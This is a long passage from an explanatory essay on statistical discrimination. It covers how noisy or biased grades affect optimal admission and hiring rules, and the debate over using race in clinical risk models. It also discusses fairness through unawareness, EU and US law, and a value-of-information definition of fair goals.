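Jørgensen and colleagues apply the formula to university admissions. Ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Admitting someone with ability $A$ is worth $A-1$ to the university, so it gains only from admitting people with an ability above 1, who make up 15.9 percent of each group. The university knows each applicant's grade and group, and the noise in the grades has a variance of 1 in one group and 2 in the other.

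The reliabilities are 1/2 and 1/3, so the university expects an ability of $G/2$ from an applicant with grade $G$ in the first group and $G/3$ from one in the second. To reach an expected ability of 1, the first applicant needs a grade of 2 and the second a grade of 3. Under the optimal policy, the university uses these grades as its bars and admits 7.9 percent of the first group and 4.2 percent of the second.

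| True ability | Chance of admission: accurate grades, bar of 2 | Noisy grades, bar of 3 | Noisy grades, bar of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 1 | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 24% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% | 76% |
| Whole group | 7.9% | 4.2% | 12.4% |

An applicant with a true ability of 2 is admitted half the time if their group's grades are accurate and about a quarter of the time if they are noisy. The university accepts 33 percent of the people worth admitting in the group with accurate grades and 16 percent in the group with noisy grades. It would treat the groups alike if it could observe ability, so the disparity comes from the grades rather than the university's goal.

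Jørgensen and colleagues find the optimal policy intuitively unfair because the groups are equally able but have different admission rates. They are unsure whether any other realisable policy is better, since the standard fairness constraints lead to rules they also find open to objection. They suggest making the noisy grades more accurate.

If the university replaced the higher bar with a common bar of 2, it would admit 12.4 percent of the group with noisy grades, compared with 7.9 percent of the other group. Noise spreads grades out, so more people get a very high grade by luck. As the last column of the table shows, the chance of admission for someone of average ability rises from 2 to 8 percent. Those admitted from the group with noisy grades would have an average ability of 0.95, which is below the level that makes admission worthwhile, so the university would do better to admit nobody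 from this group than to use the common bar.

Noise makes grades more spread out but estimates of ability less spread out. The standard deviation of the grades is 1.73 in the noisy group and 1.41 in the other. For the estimates, it is 0.58 in the noisy group and 0.71 in the other, because the university adjusts noisy grades further towards the mean. Fewer estimates in the noisy group are therefore above 1. Applicants have to convince the university that they are exceptional to get in, and a noisy grade is poor evidence of that.

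### Why the direction depends on how many get in

If the university instead wants to admit everyone with an ability above −1, the optimal bars are −2 for accurate grades and −3 for noisy ones, and the admission rates are 92.1 and 95.8 percent. The noisy group now does better because the university admits people unless it has good evidence that they are exceptionally weak, and noisy grades seldom provide such evidence either. An applicant with a true ability of −2 gets in 50 percent of the time with accurate grades and 76 percent of the time with noisy ones. A common bar of −2 would again reverse the advantage, admitting only 87.6 percent of the noisy group. If the university wants to admit everyone of above-average ability, both bars are at 0 and half of each group gets in.

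*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows a similar pattern when the number of places is fixed. When there is room for fewer than half of the candidates, optimal selection is stricter with the group whose scores are noisier, while selection by raw scores takes more of that group's members. When there is room for most candidates, selection by raw scores takes fewer members of that group.

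The disadvantage grows as institutions become more selective. If only people with an ability above 2 are worth admitting, the bar rises to 4 for the group with accurate grades and 6 for the other group, and members of the first group get in almost nine times as often. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which candidates compete for a limited number of jobs and one group can give employers more evidence about each person. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that this group takes every job approaches one. Unreliable information therefore hurts a group most at elite universities and in competition for sought-after jobs, but it can help where nearly everyone gets in.

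### The dispute over the word "discrimination"

Phelps had no doubt that his model described discrimination. "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," he wrote, and he thought it no less important for social policy to counter it. Aigner and Cain accepted that discrimination exists in real labour markets, but they did not think Phelps's model described it. They defined economic discrimination as workers' pay being out of line with their productivity. A test score is only an imperfect measure of productivity, so unequal pay for equal scores does not show discrimination in this sense.

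They add a point about averages. If competition forces employers to pay each worker's expected productivity, the average pay in a group is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)\,\mu+\gamma\,G\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mu+\gamma\,\mu=\mu.$$

In the pay example, less reliable scores reduce pay for the second group's high scorers and raise it for its low scorers. These effects cancel out, so both groups earn 50 on average. On this account, a law requiring equal pay for equal scores would not help the disadvantaged group as a whole, because its low scorers would lose what its high scorers gained.

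Aigner and Cain therefore separate group discrimination from individual discrimination. Group discrimination occurs when a group's average pay is not proportional to its average productivity. Individual discrimination occurs when people in the same group have equal ability but receive unequal pay, and no employer with an imperfect test can avoid it. An employer who pays all college graduates their average productivity underpays the most productive and overpays the least productive, but does not disadvantage graduates as a group. Fang and Moro instead ask whether two workers with the same expected productivity receive different pay, and they too find no economic discrimination in Phelps's model.

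The defence is right that average pay is equal across the two groups, but it leaves out the size of individual errors. A worker with an ability of 70 can expect to earn 66 in the first group and 60 in the second. The employer's estimates typically miss by about 4.5 points in the first group and 7.1 in the second. Members of the second group therefore bear more risk of being misjudged. The able ones among them lose pay, while the less able gain.

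Researchers on algorithmic fairness tend to start from these errors. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, explain that these researchers typically call one procedure fairer than another if its accuracy is more equal across groups. By that standard, unequal reliability is a fairness problem even when the groups' average pay is the same. Economists who study statistical discrimination more often ask why a rational employer would treat the groups differently.

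Part of the disagreement is about what "discrimination" means. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines it as different treatment of "ostensibly equal" people because of their identity, but notes that one must still specify how they are equal and whether the comparison is between individuals or averages. The pay example involves discrimination if equal means having the same score, but not if it means having the same average ability as a group. But Aigner and Cain's defence also includes a factual prediction that equally able groups will earn the same on average, which is true only under special conditions.

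### When equal ability no longer brings equal pay

Aigner and Cain found one exception themselves. An employer who dislikes risk may prefer a worker whose productivity is fairly certain to one who might turn out excellent or terrible. For a simple form of risk aversion, the employer values a worker at

$$\mathbb{E}(A\mid G)-k\,\mathrm{Var}(A\mid G),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(A\mid G)=\sigma_A^2\,(1-\gamma),$$

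where $k$ expresses how much the employer dislikes risk and the variance measures how uncertain ability remains once the score is known. In the pay example, that variance is 20 in the first group and 50 in the second. With $k=0.1$, average pay falls to 48 in the first group and 45 in the second. Aigner and Cain count this as economic discrimination, although they concede that one could avoid the label by treating reliable test-taking as part of a worker's productivity.

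Aigner and Cain doubted that employers' aversion to risk explained much of the pay gap between Black and white workers. Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30 percent less than white workers with the same years of schooling, which seemed too large a discount for risk. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, employers who mind risk less would bid up the wages of the undervalued group, and a large discount would give someone a reason to develop better tests. The model also predicts that low-scoring members of the group with less reliable scores may earn more than members of the other group with the same scores, and Aigner and Cain knew of no evidence for this.

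A second exception can arise without any dislike of risk. Average pay is equal only if wages can match each worker's expected productivity, however low. If an employer has to pay a minimum wage, or a university can only accept or reject applicants, low scorers in the noisy group lose the advantage that would have offset the high scorers' losses. Aigner and Cain illustrate this with an extreme case in which the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for black workers, and employers profit only from hiring people of above-average ability. Half the white workers get jobs and no black workers do. Aigner and Cain considered this model more relevant to college admissions than to the labour market, and the noisy-grade example is of the same type. Their result about equal average pay therefore does not support the two admission bars.

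Job assignment creates a third exception. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination*, say that statistical discrimination occurs if two groups with the same skills but different signals of skill receive different average pay. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness*, show that such a pay gap is to be expected when firms can choose each worker's task.

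For example, suppose half of each group is skilled. A complex job yields 100 with a skilled worker and 0 with an unskilled one, and a simple job yields 60 with anyone. If the firm can tell who is skilled in one group, it assigns everyone correctly, and average output and pay are 80. If it can tell nothing about the other group, it puts everyone in that group in the simple job, where they earn 60, because the complex job would yield only 50 on average. The gap reflects the value of information, which lets the firm choose the better job for each person.

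Escudé and colleagues prove that if one of two equally skilled groups has less informative signals, no firm will pay that group more than the other on average, and some firms will pay it less. When neither group's signals are more informative overall, some firms favour one group and some the other. They call discrimination "inevitable" in this sense. The proof assumes that workers receive the full value they are expected to produce, so the pay gap reflects output lost through poor assignments. Better information about the group with less informative signals would recover that output.

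Unequal reliability can also create a difference in ability where none existed. In a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz, which Fang and Moro summarise, workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they look for a job. The best investment is

$$X=\frac{b}{c}\,\gamma,$$

where $b$ is the productivity gained from a unit of investment and $c$ measures how costly it is. If employers give little weight to people's scores, those people gain little from improving them. With the reliabilities of the pay example, the second group would invest five-eighths as much as the first. Its members would then be less productive on average and earn less, though they started with the same talent. An economist who compared only the productivity of the two groups at the moment of hiring would find no discrimination.

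### Recent work on unequal information

Onuchic describes a cynical reading of Phelps in which biased information is unfortunate but a fact of life. She replies that in some newer models, employers can choose how they learn about workers. An experiment on American hiring suggests that this choice matters. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, assigning names and qualifications at random.

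For management jobs, a black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five. The gap in callback rates was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 in office and administrative support. These figures imply that roughly 18 percent of the white men's applications for management jobs led to a callback, so employers were selecting a small minority of applicants. Noise does the most harm when so few are selected.

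Braun and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which all groups are equally productive and standardised criteria are equally accurate for everyone, but subjective judgments are noisier for minority applicants. If so, gaps should shrink where employers can rely on verifiable facts. Two credentials provided a test: an internship involving sales and clients, and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs that left little room for subjective judgment, the internship narrowed the gap between white men and other applicants by 4.1 points, and the skills narrowed it by 3.7. The gap in those jobs was only about 2 points, so the estimates imply that it closed, though they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. In jobs that left more to judgment, the credentials did not narrow the gap.

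Because the credentials were assigned at random, the narrowing can be attributed to them, but the contrast between types of job was not part of the experiment. The study also did not measure how accurately employers judged each group. In addition, a prejudiced manager would find it easier to act on prejudice where no test constrains the decision. The findings therefore fit the theory of unequal reliability but do not rule out the older explanation, hostility.

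Better information about a group can lower its members' average pay. Aigner and Cain assumed that employers know each group's true average, because those who don't should lose out to competitors. In their 2025 paper, Escudé and colleagues drop this assumption and separate two effects of better information. Better assignment of workers to tasks never lowers average pay, but correcting a false belief about the group can. If half of a group is skilled but employers believe 60 percent is, then with a single task and no information about individual workers, everyone earns 60 percent of a skilled worker's wage. A perfect test would lower the average to 50 percent. More information about everyone reliably narrows the pay gap between equally skilled groups only under strict conditions, and otherwise it can widen the gap.

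Applicants may also change their behaviour when a test improves. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies applicants who can prepare for a test, which takes less effort for the better qualified. A more precise test makes preparation less risky, so more unqualified people prepare and pass. When the test is already very precise, this effect outweighs the reduction in random errors, and further precision harms the institution. Groups with noisier tests still have lower approval rates in this model, but an institution deciding whom to invite to apply may prefer them, because fewer of their unqualified members prepare. This reverses the result in Escudé and colleagues' 2022 paper, where a firm that pays for interviews is less inclined to interview the group whose signals are less informative. The results differ because applicants in the 2022 model cannot influence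 what the firm observes. If the institution in Si and Zhou's model commits to a high enough standard before anyone prepares, more precision always helps it.

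## Is it fairer to hide group membership from the rule?

One way to stop a rule from treating two groups differently is to hide group membership from whoever applies it, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". A university that doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to has to set the same bar for everyone, which looks impartial. But it also can't correct for the data if they are misleading in different ways for different groups.

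### Grades with a built-in penalty

Jørgensen and colleagues describe a university whose applicants come from two equally large and equally able groups. Ability $A$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Admitting someone is worth $A$, so the university wants everyone of above-average ability. The grades, however, favour one group ($S=1$) and penalise the other ($S=-1$):

$$G=A+\alpha S.$$

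There is no random noise. If the bias $\alpha$ is 1, members of the favoured group get one point too many and members of the penalised group one point too few. "Able" in the table means above average.

| Usable inputs | Optimal policy | Favoured group admitted | Penalised group admitted | Able members of the penalised group admitted | Expected utility per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Admit grades above 0 | 84% | 16% | 32% | 0.24 |
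| Grade and group | Admit above 1 (favoured) or −1 (penalised) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.40 |

The single bar rejects two thirds of the able applicants in the penalised group and admits two thirds of the weak applicants in the favoured group. Using a separate bar for each group produces no mistakes, because a university that knows an applicant's group can undo the bonus or penalty and work out the applicant's exact ability. Jørgensen and colleagues call the single-bar policy unacceptable. They think no policy based on grades alone would be ethically acceptable here, and that the university should collect better data.

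Whether hiding group membership is fairer depends on why it is informative. In the hair example, knowing applicants' sex made things worse for strong women because sex predicted strength. In the grading example, group membership does not predict ability. It is useful only because it indicates how far a grade misstates ability, and using it helps exactly the people whose grades understated their ability.

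Telling the rule an applicant's group does not always make up for inaccurate data. In another version by Jørgensen and colleagues, one group's weak members get accurate grades, but each able member gets the negative of their ability as a grade, so an ability of 1 becomes a grade of −1. A member of that group with a grade of −1 is then equally likely to have an ability of 1 or −1. Admitting all such applicants has the same expected utility as admitting none, so a policy that rejects the entire group counts as optimal.

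### What a blind rule can still infer

Hiding the group also does not keep it out of the decision if other inputs reveal it. Suppose the bias in the grades is 2 instead of 1. An applicant with a grade of 1 is either a favoured person with an ability of −1 or a penalised person with an ability of 3. The first is about 55 times as likely, so the university should expect an ability of about −0.9 and reject the applicant. Likewise, it should admit someone with a grade of −1, who is probably an able member of the penalised group. The optimal policy based on grades alone now admits people with grades between −2 and 0, rejects those between 0 and 2, and admits those above 2. It admits 52 percent of the favoured group and 48 percent of the penalised group. No university would announce such a rule, but a program that maximises expected utility could arrive at it without receiving the group as an input.

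Zhu (2025), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, explains how such inferences arise in general. Let $f(i,x)$ be the best estimate for a member of group $i$ with other inputs $x$. A decision maker who sees only $x$ will use the average

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,f(i,x),$$

where $w_i(x)$ is the share of people with inputs $x$ who belong to group $i$. Because these weights change with $x$, an input can raise or lower the score merely by indicating the group. Zhu proposes keeping the weights constant. The program learns from data that include group membership, and then everyone with the same $x$ gets the same score, averaged over the groups in fixed proportions.

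This works well against proxies. In the hair example, the expected strength is 1 for any man and −1 for any woman, whatever their hair. With equal weights everyone scores 0, so hair length no longer matters. But the method doesn't correct biased grades. The expected ability of someone with grade $G$ is $G-1$ in the favoured group and $G+1$ in the penalised group, which average to $G$. The university would still admit 84 percent of the favoured group and 16 percent of the penalised group. Zhu finds that the method copes with several flaws in data "to a significant extent", but correcting a penalty of this kind requires treating people with the same grade differently.

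### Family history and bowel cancer

A similar problem appears in real medical data. Doctors often ask whether a patient's relatives have had cancer, but Black patients in the United States are less likely to know or to have a complete answer on record. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined how this affects predictions of colorectal (bowel) cancer. It used a long-running survey of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, 69 percent of them Black and the rest White. Most had joined through community health centres in the American South.

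About 5.9 percent of Black participants reported a family history of the cancer, compared with 8.4 percent of White participants, although Black participants developed it slightly more often. White participants who reported a family history had 74 percent higher odds of developing the cancer within ten years (an odds ratio of 1.74). Among Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so a reported family history was of almost no use in predicting the cancer.

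Zink and colleagues then compared two models with the same information on age, sex, past screening and habits. The race-blind model gave a reported family history the same weight for everybody, an odds ratio of 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black ones. The second model allowed both a person's overall risk and the weight of family history to vary by race. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4 percent under the second. If doctors used the second model instead of the race-blind one to decide whom to screen, more Black patients would be screened.

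Including race barely changed the model's accuracy on the usual measure, the probability that it ranks a random person who develops the disease above a random person who does not. This rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for White participants. The predicted risks improved more clearly. The race-blind model had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and including race largely fixed this.

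Poor records probably explain only part of the shift. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 38 percent higher odds of cancer than White participants. Even if one in ten of these Black participants had an unreported family history that raised their odds by 74 percent, the group's odds would rise by only about 7 percent. Zink and colleagues mention unequal access to care, screening and environmental conditions as other likely causes. Including race in their model therefore corrected an unreliable input and also served as a proxy for risks that nobody had measured. The correction resembles the grading example and the proxy resembles the hair example, except that here a higher estimate brings people something they may need.

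### The argument from patients' welfare

*Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) argues that doctors should use race whenever it improves predictions. The argument has five main premises.

1. The goal of care is the greatest total welfare of patients, counting the benefits and costs of treatment.
2. One patient's treatment does not affect other patients.
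3. Clinicians know the correct probability of illness for patients with given characteristics, both with and without race among them.
4. The illness in the data is what matters for the patient's welfare, and not a stand-in for it.
5. Among patients who are otherwise alike on paper, the probability of illness differs by race.

It follows that deciding with race produces at least as much welfare as deciding without it, and more if race changes the best treatment for some patients. This is the theorem about free information again, and nothing in it is special to race. Manski and colleagues also derive the size of the gain:

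$$\text{gain}=\text{share of patients whose best treatment changes}\times\text{their average benefit from the change}.$$

The theorem gives patients a stronger guarantee than it gave the factory's applicants. A clinician whose goal is the patients' welfare picks the best treatment for each racial group separately, so no group can do worse on average than under a common treatment, although individual patients may.

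An invented example by Manski and colleagues shows who is harmed when a dosing rule ignores race. Black patients do best on a dose of 4 and White patients on a dose of 2. With a dose of $t$, health is $8-(t-4)^2$ for Black patients and $10-(t-2)^2$ for White patients.

| Dose | Health of Black patients | Health of White patients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for Black patients, 2 for White patients | 8.0 | 10.0 |
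| 2 for everyone | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 for everyone | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 2.4 for everyone | 5.4 | 9.8 |

If 80 percent of patients are White, a clinician who doesn't know a patient's race does best by giving everyone a dose of 2.4. Each Black patient then loses about sixteen times as much health as each White patient, because 2.4 is an average and so lies close to the best dose for the majority. Giving everyone the same dose also more than doubles the gap in health between the two groups.

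Critics of using race often point out that it is a social category and not a cause of disease. Manski and colleagues reply that a prediction needs only a stable statistical association. They agree that society should act against the conditions that make some groups sicker, and they add an earlier period to their model in which society can do so. But they argue that once a patient is in the consulting room, the best treatment still depends on that patient's current risk.

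The third premise is hard to meet because real models must learn probabilities from limited data. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) predicted whether cancer would return after surgery in 4,230 patients in Southern California. Without race, the predicted risks fitted Black patients worst, and adding race improved the fit. If everyone with a predicted risk of 5 percent or more received follow-up, the model with race would miss fewer recurrences among Hispanic patients (9.2 instead of 12.0 percent) but more among White patients (7.9 instead of 3.1 percent).

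When Khor and colleagues weighed missed recurrences against unnecessary follow-up, including race slightly improved results for Hispanic and Asian patients and slightly worsened them for Black and White patients. Two other models, which let the effect of every risk factor vary by group, did worse overall than the race-blind model, perhaps because their training data included only about 500 Black and 500 Asian patients. So the guarantee that including race harms no group holds for a clinician with perfect probabilities but can fail for a fitted model.

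Manski and colleagues mention another condition, that the race a clinician attributes to a patient must match the category the patient would have had in the study behind the prediction. They leave open what follows if the two don't match.

### How much is race worth?

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues measured the gain from including race in risk estimates for three diseases. They took established risk models that include race and assumed their estimates were correct. For the race-blind version, they averaged the estimates a person would get as a member of each racial group, weighted by how common each group is among people with the same other characteristics. They counted a benefit of 1 for each person with the disease who was treated or screened, then subtracted a fixed penalty for everyone treated or screened, with or without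 the disease.

| Disease | People who get the same decision either way | Benefit of the race-blind model per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from including race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The race-blind estimates were far off for some groups, but correcting them brought only a small gain. By Manski and colleagues' formula, the gain is small because few decisions change, and those that do concern people close to the cut-off, who have little to gain. Doctors might prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a cardiovascular risk of 7.5 percent or more. At exactly 7.5 percent, the expected benefit only just makes up for the drug's downsides. If including race raises someone's estimate from 7 to 8.5 percent, that person now gets the drug, and the expected gain is 8.5 − 7.5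 = 1 percentage point, or 0.01. In the cardiovascular data, about 200 people in 10,000 get a different decision, and their total gain is 2.0, an average of 0.01 each.

This reasoning fails when treatment is scarce. If there were only enough statins for people with a risk above 12 percent, those near the cut-off would benefit greatly from getting them. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would then add a benefit of about 80 per 10,000 Black patients to the 533 from the race-blind model. But scarcity violates Manski and colleagues' second premise, because treating one patient leaves fewer doses for others. Including race could raise total welfare while leaving some groups with fewer treatments and worse health.

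The low figures for ordinary care depend on the assumption that the benefit of treatment doesn't vary by race, and they may not apply to other diseases. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Sharad Goel, who worked on the study, said it showed statistical errors on both sides. Race adds predictive power even though it is a messy social category, but more information is often worth less than people assume.

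### Does using race make it look real?

Some doctors object to adjusting for race even when it improves predictions. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, David Jones, who teaches the culture of medicine at Harvard, argues that doctors' use of race encourages people to think of it as real and to use it outside medicine. He also doubts that racial categories can guide individual care. Barack Obama identifies as Black but has a White mother and no West African ancestry, so an adjustment based on a gene variant common in West Africa would be wrong for him. Jessica Cerdeña of the University of Connecticut asks whether doctors should guess a patient's race or rely on the patient's own description, which may not reflect how others have treated that person.

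The history of medicine gives some support to these worries. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces race-based correction to the spirometer, a nineteenth-century device that measures how much air a person can breathe out. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor, found lower readings among enslaved people and took them as proof that Black people were suited to slavery. Later researchers kept treating the difference as innate, although poverty, malnutrition and bad air can harm the lungs. Manufacturers eventually built a correction into the device, so a Black patient needed a lower reading than a White patient to count as ill.

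That correction also shows why the fourth premise matters. If Black patients' average is low because many of them have damaged lungs, a racial adjustment can predict very well how much air a Black patient will breathe out and still be a poor way to tell whether the patient is healthy. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) cites a finding that race-specific equations did not predict breathlessness any better.

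Manski and colleagues' model does not include harm to public attitudes, but a utilitarian could add it and weigh it against the gain from better decisions. Even a modest harm could outweigh a gain of 2 per 10,000 patients, but the harm would have to be much larger to outweigh a gain of 80 per 10,000. Nobody in this debate has measured this harm, so Coots and colleagues' figures show only how large it would need to be to outweigh the gain.

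Both sides would prefer to replace race with the factors it stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested how far this is possible for lung function. In a large British data set, adding race to a model with height reduced the average error for Black people by 47 percent. Once the model also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status, adding race reduced the error by only 25 percent. In American data, including the two body measurements cut the reduction from 30 percent to 1 percent, but it was 11 percent once the model also included immigration status. For kidney function, Manski and colleagues note that race adds nothing to newer equations based on a protein called cystatin C.

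Manski expects race to remain useful for another ten or twenty years, until such measurements are common. Jones replies that people have been promising them for twenty years, and that they have been delayed because race is convenient to use. If he is right, allowing race as an input weakens the incentive to collect better data, a drawback that the one-off calculation leaves out.

Removing race without a better measure has had mixed effects. According to Horsfall and colleagues, the old kidney equation raised estimates of kidney function for Black patients by about 16 percent, which made their kidneys look healthier and delayed diagnosis and transplants. Dropping the adjustment helps these patients. Lung equations without race also make it easier for Black patients to get a diagnosis or compensation. But surgeons given hypothetical cases referred 79 percent of Black patients for lung cancer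 surgery when the results were adjusted for race and only 53 percent when they were not, because the same lungs looked too weak for an operation without the adjustment.

### When leaving out an input can help

All the results in favour of using more information assume that whoever receives it will use it well. Suppose an admissions officer knows each applicant's group but wrongly believes that the grades favour the group they actually penalise. The officer might set that group's bar at 1 instead of −1 and admit only 2 percent of its members. Hiding group membership would limit the damage, since a single bar of 0 would admit 16 percent of them.

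Hiding the group from a computer program is a different matter if a biased person still makes the final decision. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model someone who believes that two groups differ by $\delta$ when the true difference is $\Delta$. If the program reports only a common average for both groups, the person learns nothing about the difference and continues to treat them as $\delta$ apart. If it reports an average for each group, the gap in the person's decisions becomes

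$$(1-w)\,\delta+w\,\Delta,$$

where $w$ is the weight that the person gives to the program's evidence. With enough evidence, $w$ approaches 1 and the false belief loses its influence.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants guessed people's scores on a mathematics test from their age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants guessed higher scores for men, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the gap disappeared. The results are preliminary, and participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to test scores among women rather than lowered their guesses for all women.

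A policymaker may also want to restrict the inputs because the decision maker's goal differs from their own. A hospital might want as few wrong diagnoses as possible, while a regulator also cares about how errors are distributed between groups. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, study a regulator who can ban or blur inputs but cannot choose the rule. They consider every regulator who prefers an outcome with fewer errors for both groups and a smaller gap between them, whatever weight the regulator gives each aim.

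Their answer depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced, meaning that each group's best rule makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. The biased grades are an example. A common bar of 1 misjudges no one in the favoured group and 48 percent of the penalised group, while a bar of −1 does the reverse. Liang and colleagues prove that if the permitted inputs are group-balanced, banning group membership makes every such regulator worse off.

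The result changes if one group has more errors even under the rule that suits it best. This can happen when the inputs measure that group less accurately, for example because its grades are noisier. Banning the rule from using group membership can then narrow the gap in errors, but the ban is justified only for a regulator who values equality enough to accept more errors in both groups.

Liang and colleagues also consider bans on other inputs, such as admission test scores. If universities may use group membership, banning the scores outright is never the best choice, because the regulator can do better by blurring them. But some regulators may do best to ban the scores when universities are also barred from using group membership. American universities have been in this second position with respect to race since 2023, when the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at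 Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

### What the law allows

EU data protection law generally forbids processing sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk AI systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. Developers must also restrict access, keep the data from third parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The article does not authorise treating individuals differently. Equality law governs such treatment, and courts have applied it to rule against sex-based insurance terms. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so developers don't need this exception for them.

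In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to a package of amendments to the Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The conditions set in 2024 may have changed, so anyone who wants to rely on the exception should check the amended text.

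American law is stricter about the decision itself. Under disparate treatment doctrine, an employer may not treat applicants differently because of their race or sex, and good intentions are generally not a defence. Since 1991, federal law has also explicitly forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. If the biased grades were scores on such a test, the policy that admits half of each group without error would be illegal. A score like Zhu's might be easier to defend because it gives people with the same inputs the same result, but it would leave the penalty in place.

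Medicine has more freedom to use group membership. Manski and colleagues quote a 2022 proposal in which the US health department sought to ban discrimination through clinical algorithms but accepted that using race may be justified in some circumstances, for instance to address health disparities. The final rule of 2024 requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex and similar inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

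A rule that ignores group membership can also break American law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that excludes one group far more often than another may be illegal even without intent to discriminate, unless the employer can show that the job requires it. A test that passes 84 percent of one group and 16 percent of another would be open to such a claim. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to end the use of this doctrine as far as possible, and directed federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order cannot repeal the employment statute that contains the doctrine, so rejected applicants can still sue. An American employer with a biased test now faces less federal pressure to act but is still not allowed to adjust the scores by group, so the safest lawful remedy is a better test.

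## Does the unfairness lie in the data or in the goal?

A better test is the right remedy only if the employer's goal is sound. If the goal itself favours one group, more accurate data help the employer favour that group more effectively. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a way to distinguish unfairness in the data from unfairness in the goal. Their proposal turns the rough check of looking at the oracle policy into a definition.

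The decision maker first lists the essential features, the facts that count as legitimate grounds for the decision. When a hospital hires doctors, one such fact might be the share of an applicant's patients who would recover. The hospital can't know this at the interview, but it can ask what it would do if it did. If it would still gain from learning the applicant's sex or race, the goal rewards group membership, or something correlated with it, beyond what the essential features justify, and the hospital should change the goal. If it would gain nothing, and the optimal policy still looks unfair, the fault lies in the data.

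In symbols, let $F$ be the essential features and $S$ the protected attribute. A goal has *value-of-information fairness* if $S$ is worth nothing to a decision maker who already knows $F$:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(S\mid F)=0.$$

This definition does not include the usable inputs, so changing the data cannot make a goal fair or unfair. A goal that depends only on essential features is always fair, because $S$ cannot help predict it once those features are known. The university's goal of admitting able students is therefore fair if ability is essential, even if the grades it uses are misleading. A court's goal of predicting arrests is unfair if the essential feature is whether the defendant would commit a crime, because under biased policing race helps predict arrest even when it is known who will offend.

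Everitt and colleagues had already used the value of information to study fairness, but they measured the value a piece of information adds to the inputs a program actually has. *Agent Incentives* (2021), a later paper in the same line of work, notes that a program for which a sensitive attribute has positive value would use it if it got access, and that unforeseen correlations can provide that access. Jørgensen and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the value added to the essential features instead. First, if an applicant's other data reveal their sex, then sex adds nothing to those data, but the rule can still discriminate by sex. Second, if grades penalise one group, then group membership adds a lot to the grades, but using it corrects for the penalty.

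Once a goal passes, they recommend its optimal policy, provided every input the policy uses adds value. This condition matters when several policies tie. Suppose a university knows only which of two equally able groups each applicant belongs to. Admitting everyone from one group and no one from the other is as good for the university as any other policy, so it counts as optimal. The condition rules out this arbitrary policy because knowing an applicant's group adds no value.

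### An employer who would like to know about parental leave

In the paper's opening example, an employer wants as many satisfied customers as possible. That number depends on the quality of a person's work ($Q$, customers per hour) and the hours worked ($W$). The employer sees only the application, but age and gender partly predict who will take parental leave. In this example, parental leave is the protected attribute and quality of work is the only essential feature.

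The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a quarter of applicants will take leave and work 1,000 hours in the year, while the rest will work 1,600. A worker has to satisfy 2,000 customers to cover the cost of employment. The table shows applicants who satisfy 1.5 customers an hour.

| | Takes leave | Takes no leave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,500 | 2,400 | 2,175 |
| Value to the employer | −500 | 400 | 175 |
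| Value if everyone is credited with average hours | 175 | 175 | 175 |

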